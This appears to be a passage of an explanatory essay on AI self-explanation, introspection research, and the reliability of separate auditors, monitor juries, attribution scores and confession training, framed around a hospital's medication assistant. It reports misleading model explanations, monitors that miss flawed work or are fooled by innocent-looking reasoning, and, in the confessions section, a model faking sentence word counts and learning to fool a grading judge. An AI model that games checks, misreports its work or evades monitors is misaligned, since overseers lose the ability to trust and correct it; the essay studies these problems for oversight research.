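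Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about three medical conditions, employee turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas, with five models serving as predictors. Every target model's explanations improved the predictors' accuracy on average, with gains from 11% to 37%. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a gain equal to 35% of the possible improvement. Larger Qwen 3 models gave more informative explanations, but this pattern didn't hold among commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a gain of 28%, compared with 34% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5.

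Some of the gain comes from the predictors making fewer incorrect predictions that the target would change its answer. Without explanations, they predicted a change in 17% to 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same. With explanations, they did so in 12% to 20%. The two strongest predictors also benefited least. Their accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others, and their normalized gain was about 24%, compared with about a third. An even stronger auditor might therefore benefit less from the explanations than these two did.

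For the Qwen 3 models, the researchers also gave predictors the raw reasoning traces, but the short explanations helped more. The traces were more than five times as long, which may have made the deciding factors harder to find. A trace can still contain a hint that the answer leaves out, as in Young's tests, so the better text to read depends on what the auditor wants to know.

### Explanations borrowed from other models

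A sensible explanation might help a predictor whichever model wrote it. To test whether models have privileged access to themselves, Mayne and colleagues replaced each target model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They used the three strongest models from each family and excluded predictors related to the model that wrote the explanation.

| Target family | Gain with the target's own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation | Advantage, in percentage points |
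|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every model family, the target model's own explanations improved predictions more than explanations borrowed from other models, even stronger ones. But the borrowed explanations still produced between 88% and 95% of the gain. The GPT-5 models had the largest advantage, and using their own explanations led to roughly one more correct prediction in every 80.

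Models that reason before answering might have an advantage because they can reread their traces, but that can't be the only reason, since the Gemma models don't write traces and still had a small advantage. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept an advantage of 3.4 points and GPT-5.2 kept 8.9 points, although the GPT-5.2 estimate is imprecise.

The comparison also favors the target more than it seems to. The other model explained only its own answer, which happened to match the target's, and it had no record of the target's other decisions. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet listed low pay, a junior post, age and education. When the researchers gave the employee more education and a longer time at the company, the two models disagreed. All five predictors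 were right when given the target's own explanation and wrong when given the other model's.

This doesn't require introspection. A model that gives a lot of weight to length of service will probably mention it both when deciding and when explaining. An auditor that had studied a thousand of the model's past decisions might discover the same preference, but Mayne and colleagues didn't test such an auditor.

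### Explanations that mislead every predictor

In 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the target model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model and 7.7% for GPT-5.2.

In one moral dilemma, a vehicle would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, the model chose to swerve into the men. A reader who believed the explanation would have expected it to continue straight again. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

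The 5% to 15% figure probably overstates the harm, because it includes pairs on which all five predictors would have been wrong even without the explanation. Some targets also answer inconsistently, so no explanation could make their answers fully predictable. But inconsistency accounts for only a small part of the shortfall for Gemma 3 27B, because perfect knowledge of its most likely answers would have given a gain of 91%, while its explanations gave 35%.

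Most of the failures don't look like attempts to hide prejudice. In the income questions, misleading explanations were no more common when the two people differed in sex, race or age. In the breast cancer questions, they were 1.83 times as common when only one of the two patients had received radiation therapy. The models seem to have trouble describing how they use some medically relevant facts, and that should matter more to a hospital than the average gain. The gain was lowest on the moral dilemmas, at 6%, and explanations from every Gemma model made predictions worse there.

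### Training models to explain their activations

Mayne and colleagues tested explanations that models write without special training. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models called explainers to answer questions about a target's internals, using the results of experiments on the target as the correct answers. They hypothesized that a model trained to explain its own computations would do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. The explainers learned three tasks:

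- **Feature descriptions.** A feature is a pattern in the activations that tends to appear with one kind of text. The explainer receives the pattern in place of a word and describes what it responds to. If the pattern responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names".
- **Activation patching.** The target processes "Paris is the capital of", but with an activation copied from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether the target's output will change, and to what.
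- **Input ablation.** The target answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, such as "Hint: The answer is B". The explainer predicts whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what.

The main experiment on feature descriptions used Llama-3.1-8B as the target. A language model judged how well each description matched a reference label. For whole activations, which have no reference labels, another model used the description to predict where the pattern would be active in a text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, multiplied by 100.

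| Explainer | Match with reference label | Score on whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (a copy of the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (a close relative) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, activations aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, activations not aligned | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The copy of the target beat both Qwen3-8B and a Llama model almost nine times its size. It also needed less data, which matters because the correct answers used for training are expensive to produce. With 0.8% of the training features, it reached 71% of its final score for matching labels, while Qwen reached 35% of its own, lower final score.

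On the other two tasks, Li and colleagues counted how often an explainer predicted the outcome exactly. With Qwen3-8B as the target, a trained copy of Qwen was right in 64% of the patching cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 54%. For input ablation, the figures were 83% and 58%. With Llama as the target, a trained copy of Llama also did better, by about 7 percentage points on each task.

Without training, Qwen was right in 5% of the patching cases and 9% of the ablation cases. It rarely predicted that removing the hint would change its answer. The hospital therefore shouldn't rely much on an ordinary assistant's answer about whether it used passage 2, even if training could make that answer more accurate.

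### Self-access or similarity?

Li and colleagues trained a copy of the target model to explain the target, which they left unchanged. The explainer has nearly the same weights as the target, but it is an auditor because it is a separate system. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' verbalizers, which translate activations into text, also start as copies of the target. The advantage copies have in explaining the target is a good reason to build auditors from them, but it doesn't show that anyone should trust the target's own account.

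The explainer doesn't have to be an exact copy either. Llama-3-8B explained the target as well as a copy of the target did. The two models have the same architecture and similar training, and their activations are 97% similar by one measure. When the target was Gemma-2-9B, a version further trained to follow instructions matched the reference labels better than a copy of the target did, by 57% to 43%.

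The results for the 70-billion-weight Llama model also suggest that similarity matters. Its activations are longer lists of numbers than the target's, so the researchers added a component to convert between them. When they trained this component beforehand to match the two models' activations, the large model closed 83% of the gap with the target's copy on reference labels and 57% on whole activations, so much of its disadvantage had come from receiving activations in an unfamiliar form.

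The patching task shows that the copies also use knowledge stored in their weights. When the researchers withheld the activation, the Qwen explainer still predicted 60% of its target's outcomes exactly, more than the Llama explainer did with the activation. In the hint task, a copy of Qwen could predict what the target would answer without the hint by answering the question itself. This knowledge about Qwen is useful, but the copy gets it by simulating the target rather than observing what happened inside it.

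### Tests in which the advantage disappears

Binder and colleagues introduced the usual test for privileged access in 2024. They trained one model to predict its own behavior and trained a second model on the same evidence to predict the first. The first model predicted its own behavior better than the second did. However, *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports that this advantage did not appear in hint tests.

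In 2025, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald offered a different explanation. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they compared models' judgments about sentences, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. If a model could introspect about its knowledge of language, its judgments should follow its own probabilities more closely than another model's, but they did not. Models are generally better at predicting models that resemble them, and every model resembles itself most. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that Song, Hu and Mahowald found no effect of being the same model beyond what this similarity would predict.

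Karvonen and colleagues ran the usual test on behavior from real conversations. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short random-number program in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error almost disappeared. They collected many such experiments and trained models to predict whether a given edit would change a model's behavior.

Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were each trained on evidence about themselves and, separately, on evidence about the other. A model trained on the other's behavior did as well as one trained on its own. In related tests, Qwen models trained to predict their own behavior did nearly as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and was given only the transcript. A capable outside model can apparently work out many of the causes of another model's behavior from the transcript.

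This seems to conflict with the hint results of Li and colleagues, who used Qwen and Llama models of the same size. The difference may be in the tasks, since predicting a model's answer to an exam question without a hint requires knowing what that particular model has learned, while seeing that "max" and "min" might mislead a model requires only a general idea of how language models go wrong. If so, copies should help most where the target's knowledge is unusual, though nobody has tested this directly.

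Another negative result concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At low temperatures, the model nearly always picks the most probable token, and at higher ones it picks unlikely tokens more often. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comşa and Shanahan asked a model to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. They counted a correct reply as a modest form of introspection because the temperature had helped cause that reply.

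Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this is like showing people a thermometer reading taken while they slept and asking whether they have a fever. Their stricter definition requires a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They asked four GPT and Gemini models to write factual, neutral or crazy sentences about elephants, unicorns and murlocs (video game creatures). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. The models' accuracy was no better than chance, and other models judged the temperature equally well from the same text.

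This is weak evidence against privileged access in general. The software applies the temperature after the network has calculated its scores for the next token, so the setting never enters the activations. A model can infer it only from the text, as an outsider can. The test of grammatical judgments is fairer because the network itself produces the probabilities.

Other experiments provide better evidence that models have some self-knowledge. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness*, Jack Lindsey added patterns for particular concepts, such as writing in capitals, to models' activations. Barez and colleagues count this work among the most direct evidence for the hypothesis that models can sometimes report such patterns without being trained to. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to make choices using randomly assigned preferences. The models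 could report these preferences in a separate conversation, where they couldn't see their earlier choices, while other models' reports were unrelated to the assigned preferences. But training might have stored a fact such as "I prefer cheap flats" alongside the preference, and the model could recall that fact without observing how it makes a decision.

Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible on certain tasks under favorable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. Their conclusion fits the evidence, though similarity or stored facts could also explain most of the positive results. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which covers twelve models and nine benchmarks, finds that models describe their own behavior in generic terms, with no sign of improvement in more capable models.

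### Separating self-access from similarity

A better experiment would keep the text the same and change only what happened inside the model. An outsider who reads the text would then have nothing to go on. With an open model, researchers could run it as follows:

1. Write questions about invented drugs, so that the model can't answer from memory. Supply five passages and a fixed answer that cites passage 2.
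2. In half the runs, block the network from using passage 2 as it processes the answer. In the other half, block an irrelevant passage of the same length, so that every run contains a disturbance.
3. Ask whether the answer depended on passage 2. Put the question to the target, with its activations from that run intact, to a close relative that sees only the text, and to the same relative with the target's activations copied in.
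4. Give all of them the same training examples and computing budget, and test them on new drugs.

A stored fact about the target wouldn't help, because the correct reply changes from run to run. The relative that sees only the text should be right about half the time. If the target does no better, it has no useful access to this part of its own processing. By a standard calculation, about 200 runs would be enough to tell 60% accuracy from guessing.

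If the target does better at first but the relative matches it after receiving the activations, the useful information is in the activations, and a well-built auditor could get it without the target's help. If the target still does better, the relative may be a poor fit for the activations. The researchers should therefore repeat the test with several relatives and plot their accuracy against their similarity to the target. The target would show an advantage from being the same model only if it performed clearly above that trend. In that case, even an auditor that could read every activation would lose information by not questioning the target.

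## How far can a separate auditor be trusted?

If an outsider can learn as much about the warfarin assistant as the assistant can report about itself, the hospital loses little by relying on a separate auditor. AISI already describes it as typical for one frontier AI agent to monitor another. But auditors also make mistakes, some of which are hard to notice.

### Wrong verdicts with all the evidence

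Li and colleagues had a jury of three OpenAI models grade how well the target model, DeepSeek-14B, analyzed computer code for security flaws. They gave the jury almost everything it could need, including a reference answer. Each juror decided whether the code had a flaw, what type it was and whether an attacker could exploit it. A majority vote settled each point, and a fixed rule turned the results into a grade.

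The jury matched the human grade for 42% of DeepSeek-14B's 59 analyses, below the 53% baseline of calling every one correct, and it also fell below the baseline on two larger target models. It was especially poor at rejecting bad work. Of the 34 analyses the human grader marked incorrect across the three models, the jury marked only 4 incorrect, 27 partially correct and 3 fully correct. Its rejections were also unreliable. By the published counts, it marked 25 analyses incorrect, 18 of which the human grader had marked correct.

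In one case, all three jurors accepted an analysis by DeepSeek-14B that two human experts rejected. The model claimed that null characters inside a text would make a program reserve too little memory, so that copying the text would overflow the space. In the C programming language, a null character marks the end of a text, and the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the first null. If the text is "abc", a null and then "defg", they all treat it as "abc". The program reserves room for two copies and an end marker, which is seven characters, and it never writes more than seven, so the overflow can't happen the way the model described.

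The second expert had graded the DeepSeek-14B analyses from exactly the material the jury saw. The two humans agreed moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The jury's kappa with each human was about 0.15. The material was therefore good enough for people to reach similar grades, though a kappa of 0.56 also means that the human grades are noisy.

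A grader can compare an analysis with a reference answer whether or not the analysis reflects the model's computation, so an unfaithful trace doesn't explain the failure. Some evidence also suggested that the trace was connected to the answer. When Li and colleagues removed an activation pattern associated with identifying a flaw, the model's verdict changed in 15 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random patterns.

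Defenders of auditors can reply that Li and colleagues deliberately chose a test set with more than its share of monitor errors, so 42% isn't the accuracy to expect in ordinary use. The jury also did better on the simpler question of whether an analysis was fully correct. It was right 66% of the time on DeepSeek-14B against a baseline of 53%, although with so few cases the difference could be chance. A jury drawn from three companies reached 71%, but one of its members returned usable votes on only 15 of the 59 analyses. Rewriting the instructions helped less. When the jurors had to quote code as evidence for each condition of a flaw, they marked almost no analyses correct, so their errors shifted from accepting flawed analyses to rejecting correct ones.

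A stronger model, or one that can run code-analysis tools, may be a better auditor. Li and colleagues accept this, and note that GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 came out after they submitted their paper. But once an auditor is better than the experts, its agreement with them no longer shows how good it is. For code, a tester could run the supposed attack to see whether it works, but medical advice rarely allows a test like that. Stronger target models may also leave auditors with less evidence. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a study for AISI that included interviews with 25 experts, concludes that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless someone acts to preserve them.

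### Right verdicts that leave the cause unknown

In the second study by Li and colleagues, the monitor made no mistakes. The researchers gave DeepSeek-14B multiple-choice questions and added a line saying that a Stanford professor favored a wrong option. One question was about a speech by Pope Urban II that mentioned Jerusalem. The model correctly connected the speech with pilgrimages when the line was absent, but chose the rebuilding of trade routes when it was included. When the same wrong option was presented as the user's own suggestion, the model kept its original answer.

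GPT-5.4 had to identify which answers the professor had changed. It had the question, the trace, the model's answer and the answer key, and was right in all 22 cases. But every changed answer was the professor's wrong option and every unchanged answer was correct, so checking the model's answer against the key was enough, and the test doesn't show that the trace helped.

It also doesn't show that the trace was faithful. About 73% of the traces that Li and colleagues examined mentioned the professor, but a model can mention an influence without describing how it worked. They used activation patching between runs with and without the professor to find where the influence acted. An initial scan found promising places in the network, but the effect disappeared in stricter tests. The influence may be spread across many parts of the network, or the methods may be too weak to find it.

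A university could therefore use this monitor to flag answers like these for review, but it would have no grounds to show students the trace as an account of how the model decided. Li and colleagues propose that anyone reporting such a result list the links it depends on (computation to trace, trace to answer, and both to the monitor's verdict) and say whether each is supported, unsupported or only assumed. If the hospital's supplier reported that its monitor "reads the model's reasoning", such a list would show that the claim establishes little.

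Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that a reasoning trace can even make a monitor worse at catching problems, because innocent-looking reasoning may lead it to miss them.

### What an attribution score can't settle

SHAP and similar methods avoid the jury's problem by calculating how much each input contributed to a prediction instead of forming an opinion. The calculation can be perfectly accurate and still not answer the user's question. People tend to assume that raising an input with a positive score would raise the prediction, and that an input with a score of zero doesn't matter. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that neither conclusion follows in general.

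Their theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction for this case and the average prediction over a reference group, called the baseline:

Σ scores = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of each input, an input's score depends only on that input's own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties.

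Suppose a model predicts the risk of bleeding from one number, a patient's daily dose of ibuprofen. The patients in the baseline take doses spread evenly from 200 to 600 mg, and this patient takes 400 mg. Here are three models that the hospital might have bought:

| Model | Risk at 300 mg | Risk at 400 mg | Risk at 500 mg | Average risk | Score for dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 8% | 10% | 12% | 10% | 0 |
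| Flat | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Falling | 12% | 10% | 8% | 10% | 0 |

With only one input, completeness requires the score to be 10% minus 10%, or zero, for all three. A doctor can't use that score to decide whether to lower the dose.

The scores for a patient on 500 mg would distinguish these straight-line models, because the rising one would score +2 points and the falling one −2. But a more flexible model could also score +2 even though a higher dose would lower its prediction. It could predict 12% at 500 mg, with predictions that fall as the dose increases from there and are low enough at other doses to keep the average at 10%.

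Bilodeau and colleagues show that this is always possible under three conditions. The input has to vary over a continuous range. The baseline has to include values outside the neighborhood that the user is asking about. The family of models has to be flexible enough to include functions made of several straight pieces, which neural networks of moderate size can represent. For any behavior near the patient and any score, the family then contains a model with both. So if a user relies on the score alone to decide between two behaviors, such as rising and falling:

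specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Specificity here is the lowest chance of correctly concluding "rising" across all models that rise, and sensitivity is the lowest chance of correctly concluding "falling" across all models that fall. No rule based on these scores can guarantee better than a coin flip, which gives 0.5 for each.

This result describes the worst case, and the scores might be more reliable for the models people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues found that in one very simple family of curves, the sign of the score was wrong for between a quarter and a half of the models. They also trained neural networks on real tables and images, and found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing at which way to change an input and whether it mattered. LIME and other methods that look only near the case sometimes did better on tables, but not on images. The image test was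 harsh because it treated each pixel as a separate input, and a single pixel rarely matters much.

The mistake has practical consequences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that used near-zero SHAP-style scores to conclude that certain entry criteria had no effect on the survival results, although the scores couldn't establish this.

A defender of SHAP can fairly answer that it does what it was designed to do, which is to divide among the inputs the gap between one prediction and the average prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what the question is and then running the model many times to answer it. If the doctor wants to know what happens at 300 mg, the auditor should enter 300 mg. Auditors of citations are in a better position because a passage is either present or absent, and the theorem as proved doesn't cover inputs with only two values.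 They can also delete passage 2 and see what changes.

### Who chooses the explanation

An accurate explanation can also mislead because somebody picked it from many. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that has refused someone a loan and must explain why. The applicant may want to challenge the decision, so the bank has a reason to prefer an explanation that nobody can contest.

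A bank deciding which explanation to give an applicant would have many to choose from. Bordt and colleagues ran four explanation methods on the same prediction of one person's income. SHAP gave a large score to the first of the 12 inputs, while a method based on DiCE gave its largest to the ninth. Other methods produce counterfactuals, statements such as "you would have received the loan if your income had been €10,000 higher". On a standard set of German credit records with 20 inputs per person, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. The bank could truthfully mention the applicant's income and leave out a more embarrassing counterfactual.

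The bank can also choose each method's settings and the model itself. On a set of diabetes records, two kinds of model agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP gave different explanations for a patient on whom they agreed. With the credit records, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another that had made the same decision. On a set of breast cancer records, SHAP's explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to tell from its explanations of the same kind of model trained on random labels.

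An applicant's expert could rule out a method that ignores the model altogether. But Bordt and colleagues argue that the expert couldn't show that any one of the remaining explanations was correct, because there is no single right answer to how much each input contributed in a complicated model. They add that people can deliberately make post hoc explainers give misleading results.

Bordt and colleagues don't object to these methods when everyone wants the same thing. A developer looking for bugs benefits from seeing four different explanations, and they put medical diagnosis partly in this category. The hospital and its supplier share an interest in finding faults early, but their interests could diverge if a patient on warfarin bled after taking ibuprofen and the two had to settle who was responsible. The hospital could partly protect itself by writing the method, its settings and the baseline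 into the contract. The supplier then couldn't choose a convenient explanation afterwards, although the agreed method might still be the wrong one.

This argument is weaker against an auditor that only checks whether passage 2 supports a sentence, because the hospital's own pharmacist can read the passage.

### Auditors that repeat the model's mistakes

A separate auditor helps only if it makes different mistakes from the assistant, and the evidence so far suggests that language models often err in the same places.

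Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on exam questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Some matching above chance is expected, because some wrong options would tempt anyone. It is harder to explain this way why the errors of more accurate models matched more often, even when different companies had made them. Kim and colleagues also used single models to grade the others without an answer key. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct.

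A hospital might try to solve this by hiring several auditors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven developers. They had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is the judgment a citation checker makes about a claim and its source. Kohli calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

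effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as nine independent votes if φ is 0 and as one vote if φ is 1. The measured φ was 0.391, so the panel counted as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy.

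Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. Each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined judges from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most similar pair. Reasoning step by step before answering made the judges' errors more similar. Kohli also tried cleverer ways of weighting the votes, but they helped little.

Part of this comes from the test material. A judge counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, and for most of the sentence pairs fewer than 80 of the 100 had agreed with each other. But the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on the pairs where people largely agreed, and 2.0 on a different test with fixed correct answers. People aren't fully independent either, though Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth between four and six votes. Several of the models in the panel are now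 old, and newer ones could be less alike, but Kim and colleagues found a trend in the opposite direction. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judge, so combining the two isn't an easy fix.

Judges may also favor models that resemble them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured resemblance by how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy would predict:

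similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the simplest version of the similarity measure, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they should agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of questions. If they agree on 91%, that is 9 points above the expected rate out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this by counting two different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the models' probabilities. All nine of their judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of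 the test.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect among four families of open models, in a test where no judge saw its own answers. A judge supported an answer from its own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more often than judges from other families did. Familiar wording may explain much of this. Each token of a same-family answer was about twice as probable to the judge, and the family effect shrank by 61% when the researchers accounted for this. The judges also reversed their verdict 55% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

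The effect appears with recent models and medical questions too. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing US doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference was almost three places. Showing the judges the models' names reduced the average difference by only about 0.09, so the judges seem to respond to something in the answers themselves. The higher rankings might conceivably reflect real merits that the other models miss. Only doctors could settle that, and their review was still incomplete.

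This bias varies by model and subject. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five of six judges favored their own answers, but Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no such preference. Two of the judges marked down answers from models that generate text the same way they do. An earlier study found that Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favored its own programming answers but was biased against its own medical ones. The hospital would therefore have to measure its own auditor's bias on the kind of question it hears.

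Shared errors are probably the greater danger for the hospital, which mainly wants to know whether a particular answer is wrong. Favoritism matters most to someone choosing between models. The best remedy for shared errors is to give the auditor information that the assistant didn't use. *JuryProbe* (2026) describes a system that estimates when a panel judging without sources is likely to agree on something false, and sends those approvals to be checked against sources. If every model has the wrong maximum dose for a painkiller, a page that states the right one can correct them all. But the auditor still has to judge whether the page supports the claim, and Kohli's nine models made the same mistakes as one another on that kind of judgment.

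### When bad answers are rare

An auditor that catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of good ones is right in 43% of its alarms if 1 answer in 25 is bad. Suppose that only 1 answer in 200 is bad. Out of 20,000 answers, 100 are bad and 19,900 are good:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good answers | 995 | 18,905 | 19,900 |
| Total | 1,085 | 18,915 | 20,000 |

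Only 90 of the 1,085 alarms are right, which is about 8%. The same sum in probabilities is:

(0.005 × 0.90) / (0.005 × 0.90 + 0.995 × 0.05) = 0.0045 / 0.05425 ≈ 0.083

The figure is low because bad answers are rare. As the assistant improves, the auditor's alarms become less reliable, even if the auditor hasn't changed.

The auditor is still useful. A pharmacist who reads the flagged answers finds a bad one in every 12, instead of one in every 200. Among the answers that the auditor lets through, only about 1 in 1,900 is bad. The hospital can use the auditor if it has enough pharmacists to review the flagged answers. Blocking every flagged answer automatically would be a mistake, because carers would lose 11 good answers for each bad one. Pharmacists who see that many false alarms may also start to dismiss the real ones.

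For half of its alarms to be correct, the auditor would have to flag only about 0.45% of good answers instead of 5%. A second auditor could help by checking only the flagged answers. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent, it would confirm 81 of the 90 flagged bad answers and about 50 of the 995 flagged good ones, so 62% of the remaining alarms would be correct. But if it repeated half of the first auditor's false alarms, only 14% would be correct.

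The hospital also can't learn the false-alarm rate from a small test with equal numbers of good and bad cases. The monitor that was right in all 22 of its cases was tested on only 11 unchanged answers. By a standard calculation, a monitor that raises false alarms on as many as 24% of good answers could still raise none on 11 of them. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.45%, the hospital would need to test about 660 good answers without a false alarm.

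## Designs that use both

The hospital can have the assistant explain its answer and a separate auditing system check it. The explanation makes the check easier because it gives the auditor something specific to examine, such as a passage, a broken rule or a line in a calculation.

### Drafting citations, then repairing them

Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *CiteFix*, describe a repair step for a product at Amazon that answers questions from retrieved documents. They found that when one of their models, Model C, stated a fact that its cited source didn't support, about 80% of the time the fact was in another document the model had retrieved. Most of these errors were therefore wrong citations rather than inventions, and software could fix them:

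1. The model writes an answer with citations after each factual statement.
2. The software cuts the answer into statements at the citation markers.
3. It scores how well each retrieved document matches each statement.
4. It replaces the model's citations with the highest-scoring documents, keeping the number the same. A statement with two citations gets the top two documents.

The simplest score counts the words that the statement and the document share. A slightly better one also takes the user's question into account:

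score = 0.8 × (word match with the statement) + 0.2 × (relevance to the question)

A third score comes from a small model trained to distinguish documents that support a statement from those that don't. If the warfarin assistant wrote that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding but cited the passage about diet, using any of these scores would probably move the citation to passage 2.

Human reviewers graded the results on 50 questions. An answer counted as accurate only if it scored at least 80% on each of five measures of relevance, support and completeness, and contained no more than one invented fact. The table gives accuracy relative to Model C without repair.

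| Model | No repair | Word match plus relevance | Trained matcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0 | +15.5% | +15.8% |
| Model A | +7.9% | +21% | +10.5% |
| Model B | +21% | +10.5% | +21% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | +10.5% | +15.8% | +13.1% |

After repair, Model C did better than the unrepaired Model A, which costs 12 times as much. Word matching took about 15 milliseconds per statement. Asking a language model to pick the right document took about a hundred times as long and raised accuracy by only 1.9%. But these results come from small numbers of questions. On a set of 50, a gain of 15.8% is at most six or seven extra accurate answers.

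Repair can also make citations worse. Model B already cited well, but word matching replaced enough of its good citations to halve its lead. The hospital would have to test a repair step on its own assistant before switching it on.

Because the software never changes the number of citations, a statement that no document supports still gets a citation. An entailment test after the repair could catch this. The software also chooses documents by their wording, so the planted words that caused the model's errors in Khan and Bhuyan's test might cause errors here too. The software may also replace the document the model used with one that matches better. A repaired citation is more likely to be correct, but it is no better as evidence of what caused the answer.

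### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report its own violations. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers the user and earns the usual reward for correctness, helpfulness, style and safety.
2. A new message asks it for a confession.
3. The model lists the instructions that its answer should have followed, including unstated ones, assesses whether it followed each, and notes any doubts or difficult judgments.
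4. A separate model scores the confession for honesty alone. This score never affects the reward for the answer.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model couldn't count reliably, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, regardless of its actual length. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

If a confession could lower the reward for the answer, training would teach the model to hide its faults. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the method to a tip line that lets wrongdoers collect a reward for turning themselves in and also keep the proceeds of the crime. Suppose that on a hard programming task, an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a cheat has a 50% chance of fooling them, so training favors the cheat. In the confession,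 a denial might also fool the scorer half the time, but the model can easily prove an admission by pointing to the code that cheats. If the scorer accepts true admissions, say, 90% of the time, admitting the cheat earns more than denying it. Training favors honest confessions as long as the scorer accepts them more often than false ones, even if the scorer is easy to fool.

OpenAI tested this by using the same weak judge to score both answers and confessions in the word-count task. During training, the model learned to fool the judge with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate and by the end reported nearly every failure.

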